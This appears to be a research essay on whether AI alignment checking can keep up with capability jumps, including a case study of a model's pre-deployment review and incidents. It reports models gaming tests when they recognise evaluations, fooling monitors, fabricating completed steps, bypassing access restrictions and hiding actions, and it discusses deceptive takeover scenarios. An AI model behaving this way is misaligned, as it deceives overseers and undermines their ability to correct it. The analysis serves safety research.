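The time saved shrinks if a model recognises the audit. In METR's November 2026 study *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task was recognisably a honeypot.

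A model that can tell an alignment test from a capability test could behave well only where someone is scoring its conduct, though this is a different ability from telling a test from real use. Testers then have to remove the clues it used and rerun the tests, and the next model may notice clues that the last one missed.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. To estimate how often this happens, Anthropic has an AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity review each audit transcript, and a judge then rates whether the awareness shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it seemed to in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate whether this awareness made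 Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know that the audit has become less reliable but cannot correct for it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, the version of the same model with stricter safeguards. In a honeypot where it could cheat, the model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. Adding a line to the prompt that called the environment part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

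peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But it shows how a test could lose its value between one version and the next. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all in most of peralice's other honeypots, and peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. The model then cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one moved its success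 rate substantially, in opposite directions.

The two results may be compatible. peralice's added line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence, so Fable 5.2 may have been reacting to the purpose. Either way, a developer has to measure the gap between behavior in tests and in real use for each model, as OpenAI is now starting to do, rather than assume that models behave worse in real use and adjust every score by the same amount. Measuring the gap requires records of real use, which do not exist when a model is new.

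Testers already do extra work for this reason. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, and also had to test whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment. More realistic tests would help, and AI can build some of them. *AutoHoney*, from Google DeepMind, describes software that creates honeypots inside real production codebases. The researchers gave models goals that conflicted with their task, and even arbitrary goals, such as promoting mechanical pencils, led to substantial scheming. Models usually held back when they recognised a test, but in some cases they schemed anyway.

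METR's *Progress Report* (2026) doubts that sufficiently realistic simulations will be feasible. *Propensities Please* (2026) expects them to become harder to design and instead proposes a method that involves fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents. This method might save time if it works, but it examines a copy altered by the fine-tuning, so testers would still have to show that the result applies to the original model.

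### Longer tasks and less visible reasoning

Models are also mastering test tasks faster than people can replace them. METR was building longer tasks by late 2025. It released an expanded set at the end of January 2026, and its progress report for that winter already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved almost all of it. Kinniment and colleagues added still longer tasks by November. These tasks test capability, but alignment testers face the same problem. To see how a model behaves on the third day of a project, they have to create a project that lasts that long and then review everything the model did.

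Reviewing takes longer if the model writes down less of its thinking. In METR's 2025 experiments, monitors that could read a model's reasoning were highly effective at catching hidden work that required reasoning, largely because the model nearly always stated its plan for evading them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives two examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

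Reading a transcript is probably still the quickest way to find out why a model did something. When the transcript no longer contains the reason, investigators have to look for it in the model's internal activity or run more experiments.

### A change of plan in interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. For years, Anthropic's team worked towards a full account of a network's mechanisms by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that the team now prioritises work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

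Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress with experiments.

A full explanation of a model could, in principle, have let a developer examine its goals directly instead of watching how it behaves in tests, which might have removed the problem of evaluation awareness. Two leading teams no longer put that aim first, so developers should plan to combine partial evidence for some years. In the short run, though, this change in priorities probably shortens revalidation, because developers can use tools that help explain a lie or a cover-up now, while a full theory could be ten years away.

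Even 6 to 18 months is long compared with the gap between models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. METR estimates recent progress at about 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index. At that rate, models would gain roughly 15 to 44 points while researchers developed such a tool, so researchers have to design it for a model much more capable than the one they can study now.

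### The limit set by human work

If AI speeds up both development and checking, the balance depends on how much of each it can speed up. Suppose people do a share h of the work of revalidation and AI makes the rest s times faster. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

h + (1 − h)/s.

If people do a quarter of the work and the rest becomes ten times faster, the total time falls to 32.5% of what it was (0.25 + 0.075), about a threefold saving. People then account for 77% of the remaining time, so speeding up the other steps further helps little. Even if those steps took no time, the total would fall only fourfold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

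| Share of the work that stays human | Overall speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | If the rest goes 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

By this calculation, checking can keep up for now. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, so revalidation would have to take half as long to keep the unchecked gain the same. If humans still do a quarter of the work, AI would have to speed up the rest threefold, which looks achievable. If progress became four times as fast as before, no speedup of AI's share would be enough until the human share fell below a quarter.

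This assumes that the amount of work stays the same. If tests that are harder to recognise and tasks that take longer to review doubled the total work, the threefold saving would shrink to about 1.5-fold, too little to match even the present speed-up. Nobody has measured the human share of the work or how much the work has grown, so it is uncertain whether revalidation time has risen or fallen since 2023. It has probably fallen for known faults with good benchmarks and risen for faults that a model might hide.

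Besides human work, the fixed time h should include weeks of real use, because some rare failures appear only after that long. A developer can shorten some of the human work, such as reading transcripts, by hiring more reviewers, but fifty reviewers can't make one final judgement about the whole body of evidence ten times faster than five.

Development is also limited by computing power and by the researchers who choose what to try. These limits seem likely to slow development less than the need for human judgement slows checking, so the comparison probably doesn't favour safety. This is because developers can measure progress with a benchmark or a loss curve, while nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a model is aligned.

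### When AI does the checking

Some results suggest that h could become very small. Chen and colleagues found that their agents did no better when given ideas from experienced researchers, and concluded that current agents may not need such guidance. If the same were true of auditing, testing and writing up the evidence, people might do perhaps 1% of the work, and checking could speed up about as much as development.

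Chen and colleagues make this case only for well-characterised failures, where a benchmark shows whether a fix worked. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets the AI's errors pass. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact. It accepts that alignment research may have to be automated to keep pace, but stresses that people need tools to inspect the runs and decide whether the output is useful.

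The objection is more serious when the AI is judging its own successor. A developer wants to use the newest model as a checker because it is the most capable, but its alignment is also the least certain. If each model approves the next and is right 95% of the time, the chance that ten approvals are all correct is about 60%, assuming the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since a misaligned model that was wrongly approved would then help decide whether to approve the next one.

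An older model is easier to trust as a monitor because it has a longer record, but it may also be easier to fool. METR found that models with longer time horizons were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors. Large monitors can also be fooled by smaller models. A model with eight billion parameters learned to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o after being fine-tuned against it, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o is about 25 times as large.

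Developers can test an AI checker by planting flaws in a model and counting how many the checker finds, as Anthropic did with its auditing agents. This reduces the need to trust the checker, but evaluation awareness can undermine this test too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A checker that recognised the planted flaws as a test could report all of them and still overlook a real flaw in its successor.

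## A test case: Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is one of the few models for which outsiders can date both the capability gain and the first alignment check. Anthropic published the model's scores on a capability index, described the 24-hour review it held before staff could use the model widely, and acknowledged that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour. However, Anthropic does not say when training started or when each problem was discovered.

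| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Opus 4.6's release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| 24 February | Staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview | 19 |
| March | METR tests an early version | 24 to 54 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected partners only | 61 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |

### Six to nine months of progress in two

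Anthropic's best models had improved along a nearly straight line on its version of the ECI until Mythos Preview. To measure the change, Anthropic fitted one line to the models before a chosen break point and another to those after it. The slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.3 times) with the break at Opus 4.6, and from 15.5 to 28.8 (1.9 times) with the break at Opus 4.5.

The results differ so much because the later slope depends on very few models. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers a single step of 61 days. If the line joins the two models, announcing the same Mythos Preview 30 days later would have cut the slope by a third, to about 45 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.5, the line also covers the ordinary step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so the jump raises the slope less.

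The newsletter article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated how long the jump would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its author estimated the scores from Anthropic's graph at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the earlier rate, the eight-point gain would have taken about six months. The author also multiplied the two months between the models by the 4.28-fold speed-up, which gives 8.6 months.

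The two methods should agree, but a slope of 67.4 implies a gain of about 11 points in 61 days. The author accepts that the reading may be off and puts the gap at about seven points on a later graph. The mismatch may also arise because the fitted line doesn't pass exactly through Opus 4.6's score.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, which it then estimated at 13.6 points a year. That is a lead of about five months. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Anthropic made about seven months of progress in two months, which falls in the middle of the article's range.

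Even this figure is uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to test Mythos Preview. The score has wide error bars, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* provides some independent support in cybersecurity. On an index of cybersecurity tests alone, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two or three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

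### Opus 4.7 and the old trend

If Anthropic's research as a whole had become four times as fast, the speedup should probably have been visible in its next model. But Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was only about one point above the old trend. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic openly ranked it below Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview's lead came from its extra size. A commenter in the forum thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had argued that a step up in size and pretraining compute should put a model off the trend.

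Opus 4.7 is therefore evidence, though fairly weak, that the jump happened once and did not start a much faster trend. Smaller models could stay on the old trend line while larger ones follow a steeper one, and Opus 4.7 probably came too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much in building it. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had made those advances without significant help from AI.

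Later models are also evidence against the steepest slope. On 28 May, 51 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic still considered it more capable than the new Opus 4.8. At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic's best score would have risen another nine points in that time. Even at 28.8 points a year, the slope with the break at Opus 4.5, it would have risen about four.

General users hardly saw a jump, since they went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 at the usual pace. But Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version of Mythos Preview seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, so anyone who tracked only public releases would have missed the gain that made a new alignment check urgent.

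### METR's estimate

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes in an update that METR gave no exact figure because only five of its 228 tasks would take people that long. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an even wider interval, so these figures alone cannot show that the horizon rose.

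Outsiders had expected a much longer horizon. The article originally converted the ECI jump into 2.86 doublings of the horizon, or 87 hours. A commenter in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* thread used another user's estimate, based on a coding benchmark, that the horizon had grown 5.7-fold, which would take it from 12 hours to about 68. Both figures are above the top of METR's interval, although METR tested an early version, and Epoch AI describes the April version as much stronger.

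METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks a stricter measure, the 80% horizon, which is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete four times out of five. The result is clearer because this length is shorter and METR has more tasks near it. The 80% horizon rose from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 3 hours 6 minutes for the early Mythos Preview, or about 1.4 doublings. If it had been doubling every three to four months, as the article roughly estimates, that is four to six months of progress. This is close to the estimates from the index, so a jump of around half a year seems likely.

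### A dozen tests in 24 hours

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time it kept the first usable version out of internal agent tools, such as its coding agent Claude Code, for 24 hours. Only a small group of testers had access.

Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. According to Anthropic, they:

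- ran an automated behavioural audit, along with a version of the model whose awareness of being tested they had suppressed;
- tested how well the model could evade safeguards, and whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities;
- measured how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning;
- replayed a week of real prompts from staff use of coding agents;
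- reviewed its recent behaviour in training;
- tried to get it to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure. When one test included malicious hidden instructions, the model told the user about them and did not follow them. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation and approved internal use.

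The review also found warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up. These were early forms of some later problems, but the review did not show how serious they could become.

### What staff use revealed

Staff then used the model widely, and Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In these incidents, the model generally went too far in trying to finish a task. It got around access restrictions, exposed internal material or disrupted other people's work, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing a hidden goal.

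Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when it first let staff use them. It found the most concerning behaviours only through monitored internal use after the review. The system card describes them, so Anthropic must have found them within the 42 days between 24 February and 7 April. It also had time in that period to change the training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that the company added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, including exceeding permissions and doing more than the user had asked.

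Anthropic also improved its monitoring after staff began using the model. In one test, monitors had to flag transcripts in which Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task. The monitor in place when internal use began caught 70% of them, and a later one that reasoned before answering caught 93%. Staff therefore started using the model when both its training and its monitoring were weaker than they later became.

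### Whether a longer review would have helped

The worst behaviours were so rare that testers would have needed a very large sample of ordinary sessions to see them. During staff use, monitors found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's outputs. Testers would have needed to sample more than 1.5 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Attempts to get around restrictions were more common but appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, so testers would have needed more than 30,000 for the same chance.

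Testers can find a rare behaviour sooner by creating situations likely to produce it, but here the automated auditor had trouble imitating the long sessions in which the problems occurred. Anthropic also found that limiting access to a few people conflicted with covering the variety of real use. It acknowledges that the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures, and that they should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version.

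A week would have given the testers time to fix technical problems and look for subtler failures. But the same small group running the same tests for a week would still have covered few of the long, varied tasks that staff later gave the model. To cover those, Anthropic needed more realistic tests, or a slower expansion of access with close monitoring at each stage.

Some of the evidence was available before the review. An automated check had flagged about 0.2% of training episodes for the model gaining unauthorised access. Anthropic saw similar behaviour during training and was concerned, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. More hours of testing would not necessarily have given the team a reliable way to interpret the data it already had.

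An audit can also fail because the dangerous situation never comes up. Anthropic tested its audit methods on a model trained to insert flaws into code, but only after working across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed the behaviour, although the company's monitors could detect it. Earlier exercises of this kind had succeeded in finding planted faults.

### How much of the old evidence carried over

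Anthropic normally treats the good record of earlier models as evidence about a new one made in a similar way. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave this evidence less weight because the capability gap was larger than those between previous releases. The validity margin D is based on the same idea, though Anthropic did not put a number on it.

The test results suggest that D was smaller than this gap for several behaviours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes results from outside testers, who inserted the start of an attempt to compromise research. Opus 4.6 continued the attempt in 3% of cases, an early Mythos Preview in 12% and a later version in 7%. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview's rates of deception and successful misuse were less than half those of Opus 4.6. If results count as valid only while rates change by a factor of less than 1.5, the old results were no longer valid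 for any of these three behaviours, even though two had improved.

Even an accurate forecast of how often Mythos Preview would misbehave could have misled Anthropic about the risk. The company considers it the best-aligned model it had built up to that time, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Early versions took unwanted actions less often than Opus 4.6, but they could do more damage, and staff gave them harder tasks with less supervision.

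### Which date starts the clock

The speed of the jump depends on which dates one compares. Eight points in the 61 days from Opus 4.6's release to the announcement is a rate of 48 points a year. If one counts only the 19 days until staff began using Mythos Preview, the rate is 154 points a year. The second figure is too high, partly because the early version was weaker than the final one. It also compares Opus 4.6's release with Mythos Preview's first internal use, although Opus 4.6 had existed inside Anthropic before its release.

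At the old rate, gaining eight points takes about 186 days. If training began before about 3 October 2025, at least that much time passed before the announcement, and spreading the eight points over the whole period makes the gain no faster than the old trend. But this comparison isn't fair either, because Anthropic measured the old trend between releases. The simplest way to avoid such distortions is to date both models by the same event.

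The choice also changes how long the check appears to have taken. Anthropic tested alignment throughout the later stages of training, so counting from the first of those tests would include all of that work. The special review before staff use took one day, and the announcement came 42 days later. The table shows how many points Anthropic's models would gain in each of those two periods at each slope.

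| Slope | Gain during the 24-hour review | Gain during the 42 days of staff use |
|---|---|---|
| 15.7 points a year (old trend) | 0.04 points | 1.8 points |
| 28.8 (break at Opus 4.5) | 0.08 points | 3.3 points |
| 67.4 (break at Opus 4.6) | 0.18 points | 7.8 points |

If alignment results stay valid over a gain of four points, as the earlier worked example assumed, only the steepest slope would have made the 24 February results out of date by 7 April. The column for the 24-hour review is misleading because the capability gain did not build up during that day. Staff moved in a single step to a model up to eight points better, and eight points is more than 40 times the largest figure in the column.

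The capability jump clearly reached staff before Anthropic could adequately recheck alignment. They got the model after one day of dedicated review, and problems found later show that an adequate recheck needed longer. It is less clear whether the same was true for outside partners. By the announcement, Anthropic had found serious faults, changed the training and assessed a final version that it considered greatly improved. But some partners had tried earlier versions, and the new model still took reckless shortcuts when the stakes were lower.

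The 42-day period also does not show how long adequate revalidation takes. Anthropic took several months to develop a fix for an earlier problem, in which models resorted to blackmail in tests. If any of Mythos Preview's faults needed that much work, 42 days was too short.

It is also impossible to tell from one model how much difference the review made. Anthropic had not held such a review for earlier models, and it has not published comparable counts of the incidents those models caused in their first weeks of staff use. To find out how long a review should last, researchers would need to review several models for different lengths of time and compare how many serious problems surfaced afterwards. Anthropic has promised to repeat the review for future models, so it could build such a record.

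## Whether speed relative to checking is the right test of danger

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview before anyone could adequately recheck its alignment, yet Anthropic was able to find and reduce the faults that followed. A slower gain with a worse flaw could do far more harm. It is therefore not obvious that a capability jump is dangerous only if it outruns revalidation. That claim depends on five premises:

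1. Evidence of alignment expires as a model becomes more capable.
2. Given enough time, checking would find any serious failure.
3. The developer could then repair it.
4. Nothing irreversible happens before the checks finish.
5. The developer acts on the result.

The first premise is the reason an unchecked jump is risky, while the claim that a checked jump is safe depends on all of the other four. Suppose a new model has a serious flaw, and each of those four premises has an independent 90% chance of holding. The developer then avoids harm about 66% of the time (0.9 to the power of four). If the tests have only a 50% chance of finding the flaw, that falls to 36%. Slower progress helps only if it raises at least one of the four probabilities.

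### Whether alignment survives a jump

If alignment carries over to the more capable model, a fast jump is harmless. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* notes that the speed of progress would not matter if alignment techniques were always good enough. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, presents a case that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems.

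Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects the opposite. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that many different training tasks teach a model the same lessons about thinking accurately, so its abilities should spread to new fields. He sees no comparable force pulling its goals towards what its developers want. He gives the example of human evolution, in which natural selection gave humans hunger and sexual desire because these helped them leave more descendants. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception.

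In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano suggests that animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely work across the range of behaviour people now show, though it might fail at levels of ability far above human.

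A commenter on Soares's post suggests that a model might learn to do superhuman science well before it learns to pursue goals so consistently that it resists being shut down. In that case, a jump in scientific skill would pose less of a threat to its alignment. Soares's argument is stronger if a model gains both abilities together, but nobody has established that this would happen.

Two of the three behaviours compared earlier improved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and one got worse. But neither model comes close to the level of ability that worries Soares, so the comparison is weak evidence about a much larger jump.

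The danger of an unchecked jump in capability depends on the likelihood and severity of the failure it might conceal. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Developers have no comparable reason for confidence in a much more capable model. Even so, a jump that outruns the checks may turn out to be harmless.

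### More time with the same tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that checking could fail however long it lasts. He calls the central difficulty the "first critical try". Alignment has to work the first time a model is capable enough to kill everyone if misaligned, because nobody would survive to try again. Developers can learn from weaker models, but some failures may not appear in them.

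A model that wants to overthrow its developers has no reason to try while it expects to lose, so its good behaviour then is poor evidence of what it would do if it expected to win. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) compares this to judging whether someone can be trusted with $1 billion by lending them $10. Watching what they do with the $10 for another month would not help much.

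The essay also describes how NASA lost the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft launched in 1992. Contact ended after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. Running the same ground tests for longer would probably have missed the fault, because no test chamber on Earth can reproduce eleven months in zero gravity.

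Finding a failure does not guarantee that it can be fixed either. *AGI Ruin* warns that a problem suppressed by a patch may return when the model becomes more capable. A fix can also destroy the means of making later ones. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. A developer that penalises a model's written reasoning similarly risks losing a means of finding and fixing later failures.

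Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that their concerns "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow". Even with plenty of time, they argue, researchers would have to anticipate every critical difference between the models they can safely study and the first one that could defeat humanity.

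Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, defends the book and agrees that slower progress is broadly helpful, but adds the condition that alignment work done on Monday must still be relevant on Tuesday. In the earlier formula, a low rate of capability gain, r, does not help much if the validity margin, D, is close to zero.

### The gradualist reply

Gradualists expect AI to pass through many intermediate levels of ability, which would let failures appear while people can still correct them. Collier takes this view in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book. In a passage Harms quotes, Collier reasons that even relatively fast continuous progress gives humanity more than one chance.

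Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but argues that developers can learn useful things before it. They can keep training a model as its ability rises, so its alignment never has to hold through one very large jump in capability. They can also study deception in models that are still bad at it. *AGI Ruin* guesses that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after models start deceiving their developers. Christiano replies that solving deception would let researchers study the later problems too, and that failing to solve it would be fatal anyway.

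Christiano's gradualism is compatible with fast progress. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years, and possibly in months. His argument depends on the size of each step and on whether developers learn enough from it to take the next one safely. A large step can remove the chance to learn. *takes on takeoff* points out that a catastrophe could even come before the warning.

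Harms objects that practice on weaker models is not another attempt at the real task. If a weak model tries to take over and fails, its developers learn something, but they still have no experience with a model that could succeed. Carlsmith separates the question of whether some attempt will be impossible to repeat from the question of whether safer attempts can teach people enough beforehand, which people often confuse. The Moon landing was a complex task, and people succeeded on the first try after learning from missions with lower stakes.

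Much of the dispute is therefore about how much people will learn from weaker models. Commenters on *Irretrievability* point out that Yudkowsky asks whether they will learn enough, while some critics respond as if he had said people could learn nothing. One commenter adds that the essay's historical analogies cannot settle how much will carry over to stronger AI. That amount is essentially the validity margin at the point where failure becomes irreversible. Researchers can estimate the margin between two existing models, but they cannot safely measure it across that point, because the measurement would itself be a critical try.

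Collier makes the good objection that the book claims present plans will certainly fail, while its arguments show only why they might. Collier would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is likewise sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with techniques like today's would kill everyone, but not to the claim that any superintelligence would, because better techniques could exist by the time anyone builds one.

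Still, the premise that enough checking would find any serious failure is also a strong claim. To refute it, Yudkowsky and Soares need only show a realistic possibility that the tests would miss a fatal flaw, and the findings on evaluation awareness already make that possibility hard to dismiss.

### Harm before the checks finish

A model can do harm before its public release, during training, testing or use by staff, and checks that finish just before release would be too late to prevent that harm. *AGI Ruin* includes cases in which nobody has authorised the model to do anything dangerous. It might gain access to the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble a weapon, or build a more capable successor on computers it has hacked.

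Most early harm is reversible. When Mythos Preview got around access restrictions or disrupted other people's work, Anthropic could respond and change the training. The premise requires only that nothing irreversible happens, so whether it holds depends on how much power a misaligned model could gain before anyone stopped it.

Carlsmith defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. One AI agent might have it alone, or several might have it if they coordinated. Several could also disempower humanity without coordinating, if each sought power at around the same time. If one agent escaped from a laboratory six months before another, people may have regained full control by the second escape. They would be much less likely to have done so if the escapes were only days apart.

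This is another comparison of speeds, between how fast a failure spreads and how fast people can contain it. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940. French commanders had expected an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, leaving them time to move their own troops. The German advance was continuous, but it still got through before France could respond effectively. Even a careful alignment check could not make up for a similar mistake about how long containment would take.

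Kulveit and Carlsmith both want to keep the world strong enough that no single AI could take it over, because many failures would then be recoverable and the premise would be much safer. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* doubts this is achievable. People would need defences against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, the hijacking of weapons and many other threats, and each defence would have to be ready before a hostile AI could exploit its absence. Some defences might be harder to build than the attacks they are meant to stop, and people might not trust their own AI systems enough to let them help.

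### When developers do not wait

A check protects nobody if the developer skips it. Suppose one company leads its closest rival by six weeks, and an adequate check takes eight. If the company waits and the rival does not, the rival catches up two weeks before the check is finished. This is true whether the models are improving by five points a year or by 50, so slower progress alone does not remove the temptation to skip the check.

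*AGI Ruin* guesses that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If a careful company stopped when it found a dangerous flaw, it would only delay the disaster unless the others stopped too. Christiano is less pessimistic about the technical problem but sees a similar danger in the incentives. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure may not force them to solve it in time.

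The evidence of a problem may also be too weak to persuade most developers. Harms argues that they already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but that these are not blatant enough to make most of them change course. A slow rise in capabilities could prolong this, with each result a little worse than the last but none bad enough to justify losing a lead.

In the comments on his post, Kulveit gives some reasons for hope. A small disaster might convince people that AI is dangerous, or models might frighten them by becoming good at manipulation before reaching human-level general ability. Profits from more limited AI services could also weaken the pressure to build more general systems. These reactions take time, so gradual progress could make developers more likely to act on a bad result.

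### The sharp left turn, claim by claim

Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a feared transition in which a model becomes able to work well in fields far outside its training and its alignment does not survive the change. Alignment researchers who tried to make the idea more concrete split it into three main claims, with two optional additions to the first and two versions of the third. Comparing capability gains with the time needed to recheck alignment is much more relevant to some of these than to others.

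| Claim | How the comparison bears on it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities spread to many fields | Indirectly: testers have more to check, so revalidation takes longer |
| They spread to all those fields at once (optional) | Indirectly: testers have to check everything in the same period |
| The change is abrupt (optional) | Directly: this is a claim about the rate of gain |
| Earlier alignment techniques stop working | Only partly: this determines the validity margin, but more time may not produce a replacement |
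| People cannot intervene because they do not notice in time | Directly, if they fail to notice because the change is too fast |
| People notice but cannot solve the problem in time | Only if revalidation time includes inventing new methods |

A sharp left turn does not have to be abrupt, so a developer could see one coming for years and still have no alignment technique that works after it. One researcher has since pointed out that a more widely held account of AI catastrophe requires neither an abrupt change nor a complete failure of earlier techniques. In that account, it could be enough for interpretability tools to miss a model's deceptive reasoning.

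The breakdown also shows how a jump could follow a smooth rise. A model's skills might improve steadily while it lacks one ability it needs to use them well. If it then came to understand its own situation, including how people train and monitor it, it could suddenly use all those skills in its plans.

A capability jump might not require more training. A model that can write notes to itself could pass its alignment check and then accumulate knowledge until it reached a critical point. Its developer might not know that a jump had happened, because the model's weights would be the same ones the testers had approved.

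### A slow rise with a hidden flaw

If a model gains five points a year on a capability index and each check takes eight weeks, the unchecked gain is less than one point. If alignment results normally stay valid over a gain of four points, the ratio rT/D from the earlier formula is about 0.2, and by that measure the developer has plenty of time.

But the model has a flaw that no current test can detect. It behaves well as long as it expects to lose a conflict with its developers, and it would turn on them if it expected to win. It passes every check for several years before it expects to win. Checks lasting 80 weeks instead of eight would have given the same clean results, so comparing the speed of capability gains with the time needed for checking misses this danger.

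A defender of the claim can reply that revalidation time includes the research needed to invent a test that finds the flaw, so even the slow rise has been faster than revalidation. A commenter on *Irretrievability* similarly describes Yudkowsky's examples as systems that drift off course faster than their controllers can correct them. Nobody saw the fault developing on the Mars Observer, so even the slowest drift would have been too fast to correct.

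This reply is consistent, but it removes most of the claim's practical value. The developer does not know the flaw exists, so it cannot know that eight weeks is the wrong figure. For hidden flaws, the claim becomes nearly true by definition, while the ratio the developer can calculate still looks safe.

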